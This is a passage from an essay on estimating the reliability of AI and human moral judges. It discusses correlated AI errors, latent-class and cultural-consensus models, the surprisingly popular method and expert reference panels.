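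A tester can detect that something is wrong by adding a fourth judge, a second person who is also right 80% of the time and errs independently of everyone else. The two people agree on 68% of cases. If each were 63% accurate and they erred independently, they would agree on only 53%. But a tester who notices this gap may wrongly conclude that it is the people who share errors.

Medical researchers face this problem when they compare diagnostic tests without knowing for certain who is ill. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same ill patients. They tried 504 combinations of settings, with 1,000 data sets for each. They fitted a latent-class model that assumed the tests' errors were independent among patients with the same true status,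 then used a standard check for pairs of tests whose results the model failed to explain. The check flagged the pair with shared errors in 12.1% of data sets and the other two tests in 64.9%.

Okkaoglu and colleagues explain that the model tends to fit whichever pair agrees most. That is usually the pair with shared errors, so the misfit shows up in other pairs. The check could find the pair with shared errors when the unrelated tests were much more accurate than the linked ones. A tester who wants to know whether people or AIs are better judges can't assume such a difference in accuracy.

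### How often AI models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the problem. In one of its datasets, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In another dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

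Some shared errors must come from wrong options that would tempt anyone, but the cause doesn't matter for estimates based on agreement. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. Pairs of accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

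Kim and colleagues also tried using one model's answers as the answer key. This overrated models less accurate than the one used as the key, because it counted shared errors as correct, and underrated more accurate models. In medical simulations, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence biases the estimates, but treating an imperfect test as the key is much worse.

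One way to express the size of the problem is to work out how many independent judges a panel is worth. Suppose each of k judges' errors has variance v, and each pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ (0 if their errors are unrelated, 1 if they always err together). The average of their errors then has variance v(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. For n independent judges it would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

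n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For the hospital's two AIs, ρ is 0.88 and n is 1.06, so the second AI adds almost nothing.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Across 1,000 items the average error correlation was 0.391, so the effective number was

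9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.13 = 2.18

Adding more models of this kind would hardly help. As the number of models k grows, the equivalent number of independent judges n approaches 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 here. Even 100 models would be equivalent to only 2.5 independent judges. The nine models' majority verdict was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli calculated that judges with the same accuracies who erred independently would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Dawid and Skene's model did slightly worse than a plain majority on this dataset, at 70.7%, and slightly better on one of the others.

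Kohli's answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be cases where the models agreed with a large minority. It's debatable whether those are errors. But such cases can't be the main explanation, because the nine models were worth only 2.67 independent judges even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed. By a rougher calculation, ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the dataset.

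Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that errors overlapped less among small models than among strong ones. In their main panel, five small models with downloadable weights, each used with two prompt styles, chose the better of two chatbot responses. The errors of these ten judges had an average correlation of 0.206, so the panel was worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 92% on average, but their error correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.41 independent judges.

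The strong models shared few errors with the small ones. Adding five small models to a panel of six strong ones raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83. But the majority verdict of the three strongest models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven. As Hossain and colleagues point out, the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

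*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) also found, in an exploratory check, that models from different companies share errors. GPT models and two of three Claude models picked the same wrong answers to graduate-level science questions more often than expected by chance. The paper's main experiment tested how far a model's agreement with itself can be trusted. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of 50 tries, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

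All these results come from questions for which the researchers had an answer key. Computing ρ requires knowing which verdicts are errors. The correlation between verdicts can't be used instead, because two excellent judges will usually agree simply because both are right. Nobody can therefore calculate the effective number of judges for a panel that decides contested moral questions. AI models probably share at least as many errors on moral questions as on science questions, but the size of the overlap could be quite different.

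### Errors that AI models share with people

Developers train language models to predict text that people wrote, then adjust them using people's ratings of the models' answers. If most writers overlook some kind of victim, a model will probably learn to overlook it too, and raters with the same blind spot won't correct it. Hossain and colleagues suggest that AI judges make the same mistakes partly because they share training data and methods. The same reasoning applies to models and the people whose writing and ratings they learned from. But the experiments above measured overlap among AI models, so they don't show how strongly models' moral errors are linked to people's.

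The agreement rates in the previous section implied that the AI, the nurse and the chaplain were 90%, 80% and 70% accurate. Suppose they all share a mistaken view that reverses their verdicts on a tenth of the cases, so they are right on only 10%, 20% and 30% of those cases. Reversing everyone's verdicts doesn't change how often they agree, so the estimates stay the same, but their real accuracies across all cases fall to 82%, 74% and 66%.

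In this example, a panel of people and AIs looks more accurate than it is, but the ranking still holds because all three judges have the same blind spot. The ranking may not hold if one of them doesn't have that blind spot.

Imagine a society that accepts slavery. Two conventional judges and an abolitionist answer 100 questions, 20 of which are about slavery. On the other 80 questions, each of them is right 90% of the time. On slavery, the conventional judges are right 10% of the time and the abolitionist 90%. Within each group of questions they err independently. The conventional judges agree with each other on 82% of the questions and with the abolitionist on 69.2%, and the three-judge formula gives these results:

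| Judge | Real accuracy | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each conventional judge | 74% | 90% |
| Abolitionist | 90% | 74% |

The estimates are exactly reversed. The log-odds rule would give a conventional judge a weight of 2.20 and the abolitionist 1.05. Adding more conventional judges would make these wrong estimates more precise. If all 100 questions were about slavery, the abolitionist's estimated accuracy would be 10%, and her weight would be negative.

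An AI that learned from this society's books and newspapers would probably agree with the conventional judges. That agreement would make both it and them look more reliable, and a hospital or a court might mistake it for independent confirmation.

### Telling shared error from moral division

Abolitionists would fare badly even if there were enough of them to form a group. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 people labelling 500 items, with a fifth belonging to a minority that had its own answers for some items. The more often the groups disagreed, the worse Dawid and Skene's model became at recovering the minority's answers, although it still recovered the majority's. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of such methods, explains that models of this type assume one hidden answer per item and treat disagreement as a sign of unreliable judges.

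Ivey and colleagues instead give each group its own answer key. In their model, a person either gives the group's answer or answers carelessly, and competence is the share of the person's answers that aren't careless. With separate keys, the simulated minority no longer looked incompetent. The model's estimates of competence correlated at 0.81 with the real values, compared with 0.58 for a similar model with a single key. The model requires each person's group as an input, though a tester might infer this from people's behaviour.

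Other models infer the groups from the answers. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, let a panel contain several cultures, each with its own key. They give the example of members of opposing political parties answering the same policy questions. In their model, the correlation between two people's answers is the product of three numbers:

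(first person's correlation with their own key) × (second person's correlation with their own key) × (correlation between the two keys)

If everyone has the same answer key, the third number is 1, which gives the single-key model of Romney and colleagues. Their factor analysis tests for one large factor, but data from three cultures should produce about three large factors. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on the single-key model.

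A model with several answer keys is fairer to abolitionists, but it also gives slaveholders high competence scores for knowing their own side's answers. Someone looking for moral facts still has to choose between the keys.

Anders and colleagues still assume that people with the same answer key err independently, so two AIs that make the same mistakes could look like a small culture. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studies panels of AI models that score chatbot answers. It treats extra shared factors as biases, such as a preference for long answers, rather than as signs of separate cultures.

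The verdicts may fit both interpretations equally well. In the hospital's panel of two AIs and two people, the AIs agree with each other on 95% of cases, the people agree with each other on 68%, and each AI agrees with each person on 62%. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | AIs' accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The AIs have shared errors | 70% | 80% |
| The people have shared errors | 97% | 63% |
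| The AIs and the people have different answer keys, which match on 71% of cases | 97% by the AIs' key | 80% by the people's key |

If each judge is as accurate on permissible acts as on impermissible ones, and half the acts are of each kind, the three explanations predict the same frequency for every pattern of four verdicts, as well as the same agreement rates. No statistical test of the verdicts can therefore tell the explanations apart, however many cases the hospital collects.

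Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove a similar result for graded scores. In their model, each judge's score is a mixture of two hidden quantities: the quality the judges are supposed to assess and a distraction such as length. The two vary independently, follow the same bell curve, and affect the panel as a whole equally strongly. Exchanging them, or blending them in suitable proportions, leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so even unlimited data can't show which one is quality. Real scores may be less symmetrical, in which case the data can reveal two separate factors, but the tester still has to decide which one is the target.

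### What the remedies require

The simplest remedy is to count related models as one judge. If the hospital treats its two AIs as one, it has three judges, one AI and two people, and the three-judge formula gives the correct accuracies of 70% and 80%. But this works only because the first explanation in the table is true. If the people were the ones who shared errors, perhaps because they trained at the same hospital, grouping the AIs would make the estimates worse.

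It is also hard to know which models to group. In Kohli's panel, models from the same family shared only slightly more errors than models from different families, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. Keeping one model from each of the seven families left a panel worth 1.93 judges, even less than before. The safest policy is probably to treat all the strongest AI models as a single judge unless there is evidence that they err separately.

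A less drastic approach is to use a latent-class model that allows for links between particular judges. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) tried this on simulated medical data in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*. When they gave the model a correct list of linked tests, its estimates were substantially better than those of a model that assumed independence, although the results varied. They also tried allowing for every possible link and letting the model shrink the weak ones towards zero. This worked reasonably well when tests were linked only among ill patients or only among healthy ones, but under more complicated patterns the calculation often failed to settle on an answer. AI models probably share errors on both permissible and impermissible acts, which is the harder situation.

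Zhao and colleagues add hidden variables for whatever misleads several judges at once, so nobody has to specify in advance which judges share errors. This reduced error by up to 26.8% on public datasets. They usually assume that the hidden variable causing the most shared variation is quality. That may be true for a panel scoring summaries, but among judges in a slaveholding society, the strongest shared influence on verdicts about slavery would be conventional opinion. If the assumption looks doubtful, they suggest checking it against a small set of human ratings or choosing the variable that affects all the judges most evenly, but conventional opinion would probably pass both tests.

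Shin and Sala use experiments to identify the distractions. As in a consistency test, they change something that shouldn't matter, such as an item's length or formatting, and have the same judges score both versions. The changes in score show how sensitive each judge is to the distraction and whether several judges shift together. The method then reduces the part of the scores that changes with the rewrites, and chooses weights that keep the panel's scores varied across items but make them less sensitive to the rewrites. On Yelp reviews, its average error was 0.51, compared with 0.69 for the method of Zhao and colleagues. On a dataset of online comments, it did slightly worse (73.9% correct, compared with 74.7%).

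For moral cases, a tester could rewrite a wrongdoer's account in more polished prose and see whether the AIs all become more lenient. But she has to think of the distraction herself, and, like other consistency tests, the method doesn't work when people dispute whether a detail matters. She could not use it to test for acceptance of slavery, for example, because abolitionists and slaveholders disagree about whether it matters that a victim is a slave. Shin and Sala also relied on an answer key, since they used labelled examples to choose the rewrites and set the strength of the correction.

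Even a small trusted set, meaning a few cases whose answers the tester is sure of, can be a powerful test. If the hospital's AIs are each 70% accurate with shared errors, both will be wrong on about 5 or 6 of 20 trusted cases. If they are 97% accurate and independent, they will almost never be wrong together. AIs of the first kind have only about a 0.2% chance of making no joint error in 20 cases, so this short test would probably show which kind the hospital has.

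But the trusted cases have to resemble the ones the panel will decide. People tend to be sure about clear moral cases, which are the least likely to expose a shared blind spot. In the slaveholding society, a trusted set would either avoid slavery or get it wrong. Hossain and colleagues warn that systematic bias in the trusted answers could distort the estimates. They used about 100 trusted items to choose between ways of combining verdicts, and found little benefit. On eight sets of factual questions, the procedure chose a plain majority vote every time.

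*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) avoids assumptions about how errors are related. The method lists every evaluation of the judges that is logically possible given their verdicts, including those with shared errors. In one example, two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing the first answer, the second or a tie for each pair. Corrada-Emmanuel checked every way the 25 correct verdicts could be divided among "first", "second" and "tie". No division allowed both graders to be more than 50% accurate on all three kinds of verdict. At least one grader must therefore have fallen short of that standard, although the method couldn't identify which.

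The same logic limits how accurate the hospital's judges can be, whatever the pattern of errors. When the person and an AI give opposite verdicts on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. They disagree on 38% of cases, so their accuracies can't add up to more than 162%. If the person is 80% accurate, the AI can be at most 82% accurate, and if the AI is 97% accurate, the person can be at most 65% accurate. Either could be the more accurate judge. But if the hospital requires every judge to be at least 85% accurate, it knows that at least one falls short, because two judges who met that requirement would have a combined accuracy of at least 170%.

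This kind of alarm never goes off falsely if the questions have correct answers. But it responds only to disagreement, so it can't detect a mistake that every judge makes. If the abolitionist left the panel and the conventional judges agreed on everything, the alarm wouldn't go off, however high the required accuracy.

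## Using judges' predictions of how others will answer

Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes, because they know it as a large, historic city in that state. The capital is Harrisburg, but too few people know this to win the vote. Under the agreement-based models, such a minority can win only if its members have gained extra weight on other questions. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) presents a method by which the minority can win using only one question, by also asking everyone to predict how the others will vote.

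### The surprisingly popular answer

Each judge gives a verdict and predicts how many judges will give each verdict. The tester averages the predictions, compares them with the actual vote, and chooses the verdict that got more votes than predicted, even if it got fewer votes than the other.

People who think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know it is Harrisburg also expect many yes votes, because they realise that others will assume the more famous city is the capital. Both groups therefore overestimate the yes vote, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

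Prelec and colleagues explain this with two possible worlds. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% of people would say yes. It isn't, so only 60% do. The majority says yes in both worlds, so a head count can't tell them apart. Suppose that the judges know these two percentages but not which world they live in. A judge who thinks there is a probability q that Philadelphia is the capital should then make this forecast:

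forecast of yes votes = 90% × q + 60% × (1 − q)

If the two worlds seemed equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives q, the probability that Philadelphia is the capital, as 0.6 for a yes voter and 0.2 for a no voter. Yes voters then forecast that 78% of people will vote yes, and no voters forecast 66%, for an average of 73.2%. Only 60% vote yes, which is below the average forecast, so the method picks "no". In the world where Philadelphia is the capital, 90% would vote yes against an average forecast of 76.8%, so the method would pick "yes".

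### Why confidence can't replace the forecasts

Asking judges how sure they are and giving confident votes more weight does not always correct a wrong majority. In one of the surveys, people who said yes about Philadelphia were roughly as confident as people who said no, so the wrong answer still won.

Prelec and colleagues show that this can happen even with judges who reason perfectly. They compare Philadelphia with Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina, using invented numbers:

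| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is the capital, before anyone votes | 58% | 33% |
| Yes votes if it is the capital | 95% | 67% |
| Yes votes if it isn't | 67% | 17% |
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Yes voters' confidence in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| No voters' confidence in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Average forecast of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

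The two questions have identical votes and confidence levels but opposite correct answers, so a tester with only those numbers has to guess which question is which. The forecasts differ because the judges know that people vote yes more readily about Philadelphia than about Columbia. Prelec and colleagues also prove more generally that any pattern of votes and confidence is compatible with any of the answers being correct.

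### The guarantee and its assumptions

For questions with two possible answers, Prelec and colleagues prove that the average forecast always underestimates the vote for the correct answer, as long as some judges get it wrong. Their proof uses the fact that people who vote for an answer think it more probable than people who vote against it do. By Bayes' rule, the answer therefore gets more votes in the world where it is true than in the world where it is false. Each judge's forecast is a weighted average of those two percentages. The actual vote for the correct answer is the higher of the two, so every forecast falls below it unless the judge is certain of the correct answer, in which case the forecast is exact.

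The judges must reason by Bayes' rule, start from the same background knowledge and know how the vote would split in each possible world. Their private evidence must be conditionally independent. The proof also assumes an unlimited number of judges. Even if these conditions hold, the method can only find the answer that best fits the judges' evidence, which may be wrong if that evidence is incomplete or misleading.

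Judges who find forecasting too hard may write 50%, but this does little harm because it only moves the result towards the majority answer. Dishonesty is more serious, because a judge can help a favoured answer by forecasting few votes for it. The Bayesian truth serum, a payment rule that rewards honest answers, could discourage this.

### Tests on questions with known answers

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items. People judged whether a named city was a state capital, answered general-knowledge questions and estimated the prices of modern artworks. Dermatologists judged from photographs whether skin lesions were malignant. The surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21.3% less often than the majority answer. On the 290 items where respondents were also asked how confident they were, it was wrong 24.2% less often than the answer chosen by a confidence-weighted vote.

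Errors fell by 48% on questions about state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge questions. The state capital questions suited the method very well because each one named the state's most populous city. People who relied on a city's size made the same mistake, and people who knew better could see why the others would make it. On general knowledge, the average forecast was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the items, compared with 22% in the other studies, so the method had little opportunity to overturn a majority.

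The art study shows another way that majorities go wrong. Gallery professionals know that few artworks sell for more than $30,000, so they guess low when unsure. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time, because counting votes counted this shared knowledge repeatedly. With the surprisingly popular method, about 25% of the votes were enough for a verdict of "expensive".

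### Scoring the judges

The forecasts can also show which judges were better informed about a question. With two possible answers, the formula for the no voters is

score = share voting no × (1 + no voters' forecast of yes / yes voters' forecast of no)

and the formula for the yes voters swaps "yes" and "no". In the invented Philadelphia example, a third of the judges vote no and forecast 71% yes votes, while the yes voters forecast 14% no votes. The no voters' score is 1/3 × (1 + 0.71/0.14), or 2.0, and the yes voters' score is 0.8. The ratio is 2.5. In the model, the no voters gave the correct answer a probability of 83% and the yes voters gave it 33%, which is also a ratio of 2.5. The tester has worked out how much more probability one group gave to the truth without knowing what the truth was.

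That compares two groups on one question, whereas the log-odds rule needs each judge's accuracy over many questions. A tester could estimate this by treating the surprisingly popular answers as a provisional answer key and counting each judge's matches, but errors in the key would distort the count. If the key is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a judge is right on 80%, with independent errors, they match 74% of the time, and the judge's weight comes out at 1.05 instead of 1.39. A judge who makes the same mistakes as the key would get too high a weight.

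A judge's forecasts of how others will answer are easier to score than its own moral answers, because the tester can compare the forecasts with the actual vote. But the score only measures how well the judge knows other people's opinions, and a judge can know those well and still have terrible moral views.

### What the two worlds would be for a moral question

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which introduced Delphi, notes that a moral realist could defend averaging people's verdicts as a way to approach the truth. The surprisingly popular method seems to answer the objection that majorities can be wrong, since it can select the answer of a well-informed minority.

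The method could plausibly work on some moral questions. Most people know that lying to patients is usually wrong, so they might condemn a doctor's lie without thinking much about the case. A few might notice an unusual detail that excuses the lie and expect most others to miss it. As with the expensive artworks, the method would stop the general presumption against lying from being counted once for every judge.

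Prelec and colleagues recommend the method for questions whose answers nobody can check, such as historical disputes and decisions about artistic merit. But every question they tested had a known answer. Nobody seems to have published a trial on moral questions, so for now the case for using it on them depends on the proof.

The proof needs a possible world in which the other answer is correct and people vote differently. Many moral realists think that basic moral truths are necessary, meaning that they couldn't have been otherwise. On this view, if the doctor's lie is wrong, the same lie with the same motives and consequences is wrong in every possible world. The world that the proof needs then couldn't exist, so it is hard to say how people would have voted in it.

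A realist can reply that the two worlds only have to be hypotheses in the judges' minds. 17 × 23 is necessarily 391, but a teacher who hasn't worked it out can still expect more pupils to write 391 if that is the right answer than if it isn't, because pupils do the calculation. The same would be true of ethics if moral reflection tends to lead people to the truth.

Someone who thinks that moral verdicts come mainly from upbringing should expect the same vote whichever answer is correct. If 60% would call the lie permissible either way, an ideal judge forecasts 60%, and neither answer is surprisingly popular. Real forecasts contain errors, so the method would still select whichever answer's popularity people happened to underestimate.

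The method makes more sense if it is used to estimate what a community would believe after reflection. The residents of one town really could come to accept the lie while those of another came to reject it. People who have already thought hard about such lies have some evidence of what their community would conclude after reflection, and they may also know that most of their neighbours haven't reached that conclusion yet.

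In the earlier example, 62% of the town called the lie permissible, but only 45% did after a day of discussion. If residents had forecast 70% beforehand, "impermissible" would have been surprisingly popular, and the method would have correctly anticipated the considered majority. If they had forecast 55%, it would have chosen "permissible" and been wrong. A researcher could run this trial by collecting verdicts and forecasts before a series of public deliberations and checking which answers won afterwards. That would at least show whether the method can predict considered opinion. (If the target is the town's present opinion, the forecasts are useless, because the vote already gives the answer.)

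### How an underestimated view wins

Suppose that 10% of a community holds some moral view X. They expect 12% of people to agree with them, and everyone else expects 3%. The average forecast is

0.10 × 12% + 0.90 × 3% = 3.9%

X wins because its 10% of the vote is more than predicted, even though nine people in ten reject it. The scoring formula makes this result look even more convincing by giving the 10% a score of 3.0 and everyone else 0.9, as if the minority had given the correct answer more than three times as much probability.

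The arithmetic is the same whether X is the view that eating meat is wrong or the view that wives must obey their husbands. People often keep unpopular opinions to themselves and mix mostly with people who agree with them, so it's easy to underestimate how many hold a view that respectable people condemn. An anonymous survey then finds more supporters than people expected. In a society that accepts slavery, the method might let abolitionists win, but it would do the same for any other group whose numbers people underestimate.

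With ideal judges, all the forecasts for an answer are below its actual vote if the answer is correct and above it if it isn't. In this example, X's actual vote of 10% lies between the forecasts of 3% and 12%, so the judges can't be ideal. A tester could check for this, but real people's forecasts are noisy and will often fail the check even on factual questions. Passing the check also proves little. If X's supporters had forecast 8% instead of 12%, all the forecasts would have been too low and X would still have won.

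Real data on philosophical questions raise similar doubts. Bourget and Chalmers (2013), in *What Do Philosophers Believe?*, collected the views of 931 philosophers, mostly from leading English-speaking departments, and 216 members of the same departments forecast the results. They did this before the surprisingly popular method existed, but their numbers show what it would have chosen:

| View | Average forecast | Actual support | Surprisingly popular answer |
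|---|---|---|---|
| One should divert the trolley to save five people | 70.5% | 89.9% | Divert it |
| Moral realism is true | 52.9% | 67.0% | Moral realism |
| The mind is physical | 72.4% | 67.6% | The mind isn't physical |
| Empiricism, rather than rationalism, is right about knowledge | 66.5% | 55.7% | Rationalism |

These percentages leave out people who chose neither side. On the trolley problem, the method agrees with the majority, but this is weak confirmation because cautious forecasters stay close to 50%, which makes any large majority look surprisingly popular, whether it is right or wrong. On the nature of the mind, the method would reject physicalism, despite its two-to-one majority, because the average forecast of its support was about five percentage points too high. Individual philosophers' forecasts were typically wrong by about 15 points, and misjudging colleagues' views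 is a poor reason to give up physicalism.

With three or more answers, the simple rule may not produce a single winner. Philosophers asked about the main theories of ethics overestimated support for consequentialism and underestimated support for both deontology (34.4% forecast, 38.3% actual) and virtue ethics (about 24% and 27%). Prelec and colleagues have a more complicated formula for such questions, but it requires separate forecasts from the supporters of each answer.

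### Reversing the rule for language models

A tester could also ask language models for forecasts, but *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead infers them from how often each pair of models gave the same answer across many questions. Given one model's answer to a question, this agreement rate implies a forecast of what the other will say. With these implied forecasts, the original method is worse in theory than a simple majority vote.

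With two possible answers, it is easy to see why. The calculation reduces to a weighted vote. Let a be the rate at which a judge agrees with another judge, and let m be the average of 2a − 1 over all the other judges. The judge's weight is then

original rule: 1 − m

inverse rule: 1 + m

If the judges err independently and beat chance, the most accurate judge has the highest m, because accurate judges agree with others most often. The original rule therefore gives the best judge the least weight. Ai and colleagues reversed it by subtracting the forecasts that would have followed if each model had given a different answer. They call the result Inverse Surprising Popularity. For four judges with accuracies from 0.9 to 0.6, the weights are:

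| Accuracy | Original rule | Inverse rule | Log-odds rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 1.32 | 2.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 1.39 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 0.41 |

All three rules side with the majority whenever the judges split three to one, so they differ only in how they break ties. When Ai and colleagues simulated 10,000 questions with these judges, the original rule was right 79.9% of the time, a majority vote with random tie-breaking 85.1%, the inverse rule 90.5% and the log-odds rule 91.4%. The inverse rule doesn't use the judges' accuracies, but it did nearly as well as the best possible weights.

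The original rule depends on people knowing when others will get a particular question wrong, as the people who knew about Harrisburg did. An agreement rate is an average over all questions, so it can't capture that knowledge. This explains the rule's failure here better than Ai and colleagues' view that language models have weaker systematic biases than human crowds, which leaves less for the rule to correct. Their view is hard to reconcile with how often AI models share errors.

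Ai and colleagues then tested the rules on real questions with four models: GPT-4o and three smaller ones, all older than today's best. They also used the inverse rule's answers as a provisional key, estimated each model's accuracy from it, and set weights much as the log-odds rule does. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Majority vote | Original rule | Inverse rule | Weights from the provisional key |
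|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two chatbot replies | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.3% | 73.7% |
| Answer a multiple-choice exam question | 89.3% | 88.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| Predict whether a mother will listen to a health message | 85.2% | 84.6% | 85.8% | 85.8% |

Across 16 combinations of models on each task, the inverse rule beat a majority vote in 46 of 48 comparisons, though the gains were small. The original rule lost to the majority in all 16 comparisons on exam questions, as the theory predicts, but won 15 of 16 on chatbot replies. So the right rule depends on the data, and a tester can't check which one is right without an answer key.

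Neither rule helps much when the models make the same mistake. On 13,886 exam questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, the majority was right 17.2% of the time, the inverse rule 18.7%, and weighting based on the provisional key 24.8%. Random guessing among the four options would have scored 25%.

None of the tasks involved moral questions. Like other methods based on agreement, the inverse rule can also favor judges who share errors. The hospital's panel has two AIs that are 70% accurate and share errors, and two people who are 80% accurate and err independently. The inverse rule gives each AI a weight of 1.46 and each person 1.28. In about 20% of cases, both AIs give one answer and both people give the other. The people are right in 87% of those cases, but the inverse rule always picks the AIs' answer. The original rule would pick the people's answer,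 because it gives less weight to judges whose votes are easy to predict. But the hospital can't tell from the agreement rates that its AIs share errors, so it wouldn't know which rule to use.

### When an AI forecasts opinion better than people do

AI models are very good at predicting what people find acceptable. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate various acts are in different settings, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. They asked models to estimate the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 9, for each of 555 combinations of act and setting. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the averages than any individual's ratings were. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of the participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 better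 than 96.0%.

The comparison favours the models because the people gave their own ratings instead of forecasting the average. Strimling and colleagues argue that these ratings largely report what society thinks, but someone who knows that most people disapprove of an act can still rate it as fine. A fair comparison would ask people to forecast the average too. The questions were also more about manners than morals. Even so, a good model would probably beat most people at forecasting moral opinion.

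Accurate forecasts are a problem for the surprisingly popular method, which relies on people mispredicting the vote in a direction that reveals the answer. An AI trained on polls and online arguments may correctly predict that 67% of people will say Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. If all the forecasts came from such AIs, they would match the actual vote, and no answer would be surprisingly popular. Publishing a poll beforehand would have the same effect.

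Mixing human and AI forecasts is risky too. In the invented Philadelphia example, people's average forecast is 81% and the actual vote is 67%. If nine in ten forecasts come from AIs that are exactly right, the average is still slightly too high and the method still picks "no". But if those AIs all guess two points too low, the average falls just below the actual vote and the method picks "yes". AIs could realistically share an error like this, because Strimling and colleagues found that the models' errors were correlated. GPT-4.5, for instance, estimated 2.7 for reading in church, which people rated 6.4.

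An accurate forecast from an AI is also weaker evidence about its own verdict than an accurate forecast from a person. In the two-worlds model, judges can forecast the vote well only if they have a good idea of which answer is true, so good forecasts are a sign of knowledge. An AI can learn what people think about the doctor's lie without any insight into whether the lie was wrong. If the target is the community's present opinion, forecasting that opinion is the skill the tester wants to measure. For any other target, a tester who uses the surprisingly popular method should collect forecasts only from people, before they have seen a poll or asked an AI.

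## Scoring judges against reflective expert consensus

Unlike the methods so far, a reference panel requires people to think harder about the questions. A group of experts studies each case, argues about it and gives considered verdicts. The tester then scores other judges against the verdicts the panel agrees on. These verdicts form a partial answer key, which may still contain mistakes.

### Building the key

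In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, the philosopher John Rawls (1951) described "competent moral judges", the kind of people who could sit on such a panel. They have at least normal intelligence, know how the world generally works, and learn the facts of each case. They look for reasons on both sides, reconsider when they hear new ones, and try to correct for their own prejudices. They can also imagine other people's interests as if those interests were their own.

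Rawls deliberately did not judge people's competence by whether they give the right verdicts. He wanted to use competent people's verdicts as evidence for moral principles, which would be circular if he had picked the people for their principles. Likewise, a tester who picks panellists because they disapprove of lying to patients learns nothing new from their verdict on the doctor who hid the scan results.

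Rawls's list of traits doesn't include a philosophy degree, so a hospital could fill a panel of nine with doctors, nurses, former patients, a chaplain and one or two ethicists. Rawls admitted that his tests are vague, and they don't solve the credentials problem, because people can have all these traits and still judge badly.

He also restricted which verdicts count. The judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the verdict, everyone involved must have had a chance to state their side, and the judge must feel certain. Other competent people must also reach the same verdict on similar cases. If a third of them decide one way, a third decide the other way and the rest don't know, Rawls discards all their verdicts. A tester can turn these conditions into a procedure:

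1. Each panellist studies the case alone and gives a private verdict with reasons.
2. The tester circulates the reasons without names, and the panel discusses them.
3. A few days later, each panellist gives another private verdict.
4. If at least eight of the nine now agree, their verdict goes into the key. Otherwise the tester leaves the question out.

The early private verdicts record what people thought before a senior doctor or a persuasive speaker could influence them. Keeping the later verdicts private lets people change their minds, or refuse to, without embarrassment. The tester should set the rule for excluding questions before she sees any AI's answers, because otherwise she could drop the questions on which her preferred AI did badly. She should also report how many questions she excluded.

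Leaving out questions that divide the panel can make the key less accurate. Suppose the panel judges 100 questions. On 90 of them, each panellist has a 75% chance of being right, independently of the others. On the other ten they share a blind spot, and each has only a 10% chance. If the tester uses the majority verdict on every question, about 86% of the key will be right. If she requires at least eight of the nine panellists to agree, she keeps about 35 questions, and only 78% of those answers are right. The stricter rule removes most of the 90 ordinary questions, because people who err independently seldom agree so closely, but it keeps nearly eight of the ten on which the panellists share a blind spot.

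The rule still makes sense for questions that may have no determinate answer. But a tester shouldn't assume that a key is nearly free of errors just because almost all the experts agreed on it.

### Whether philosophers make better panellists

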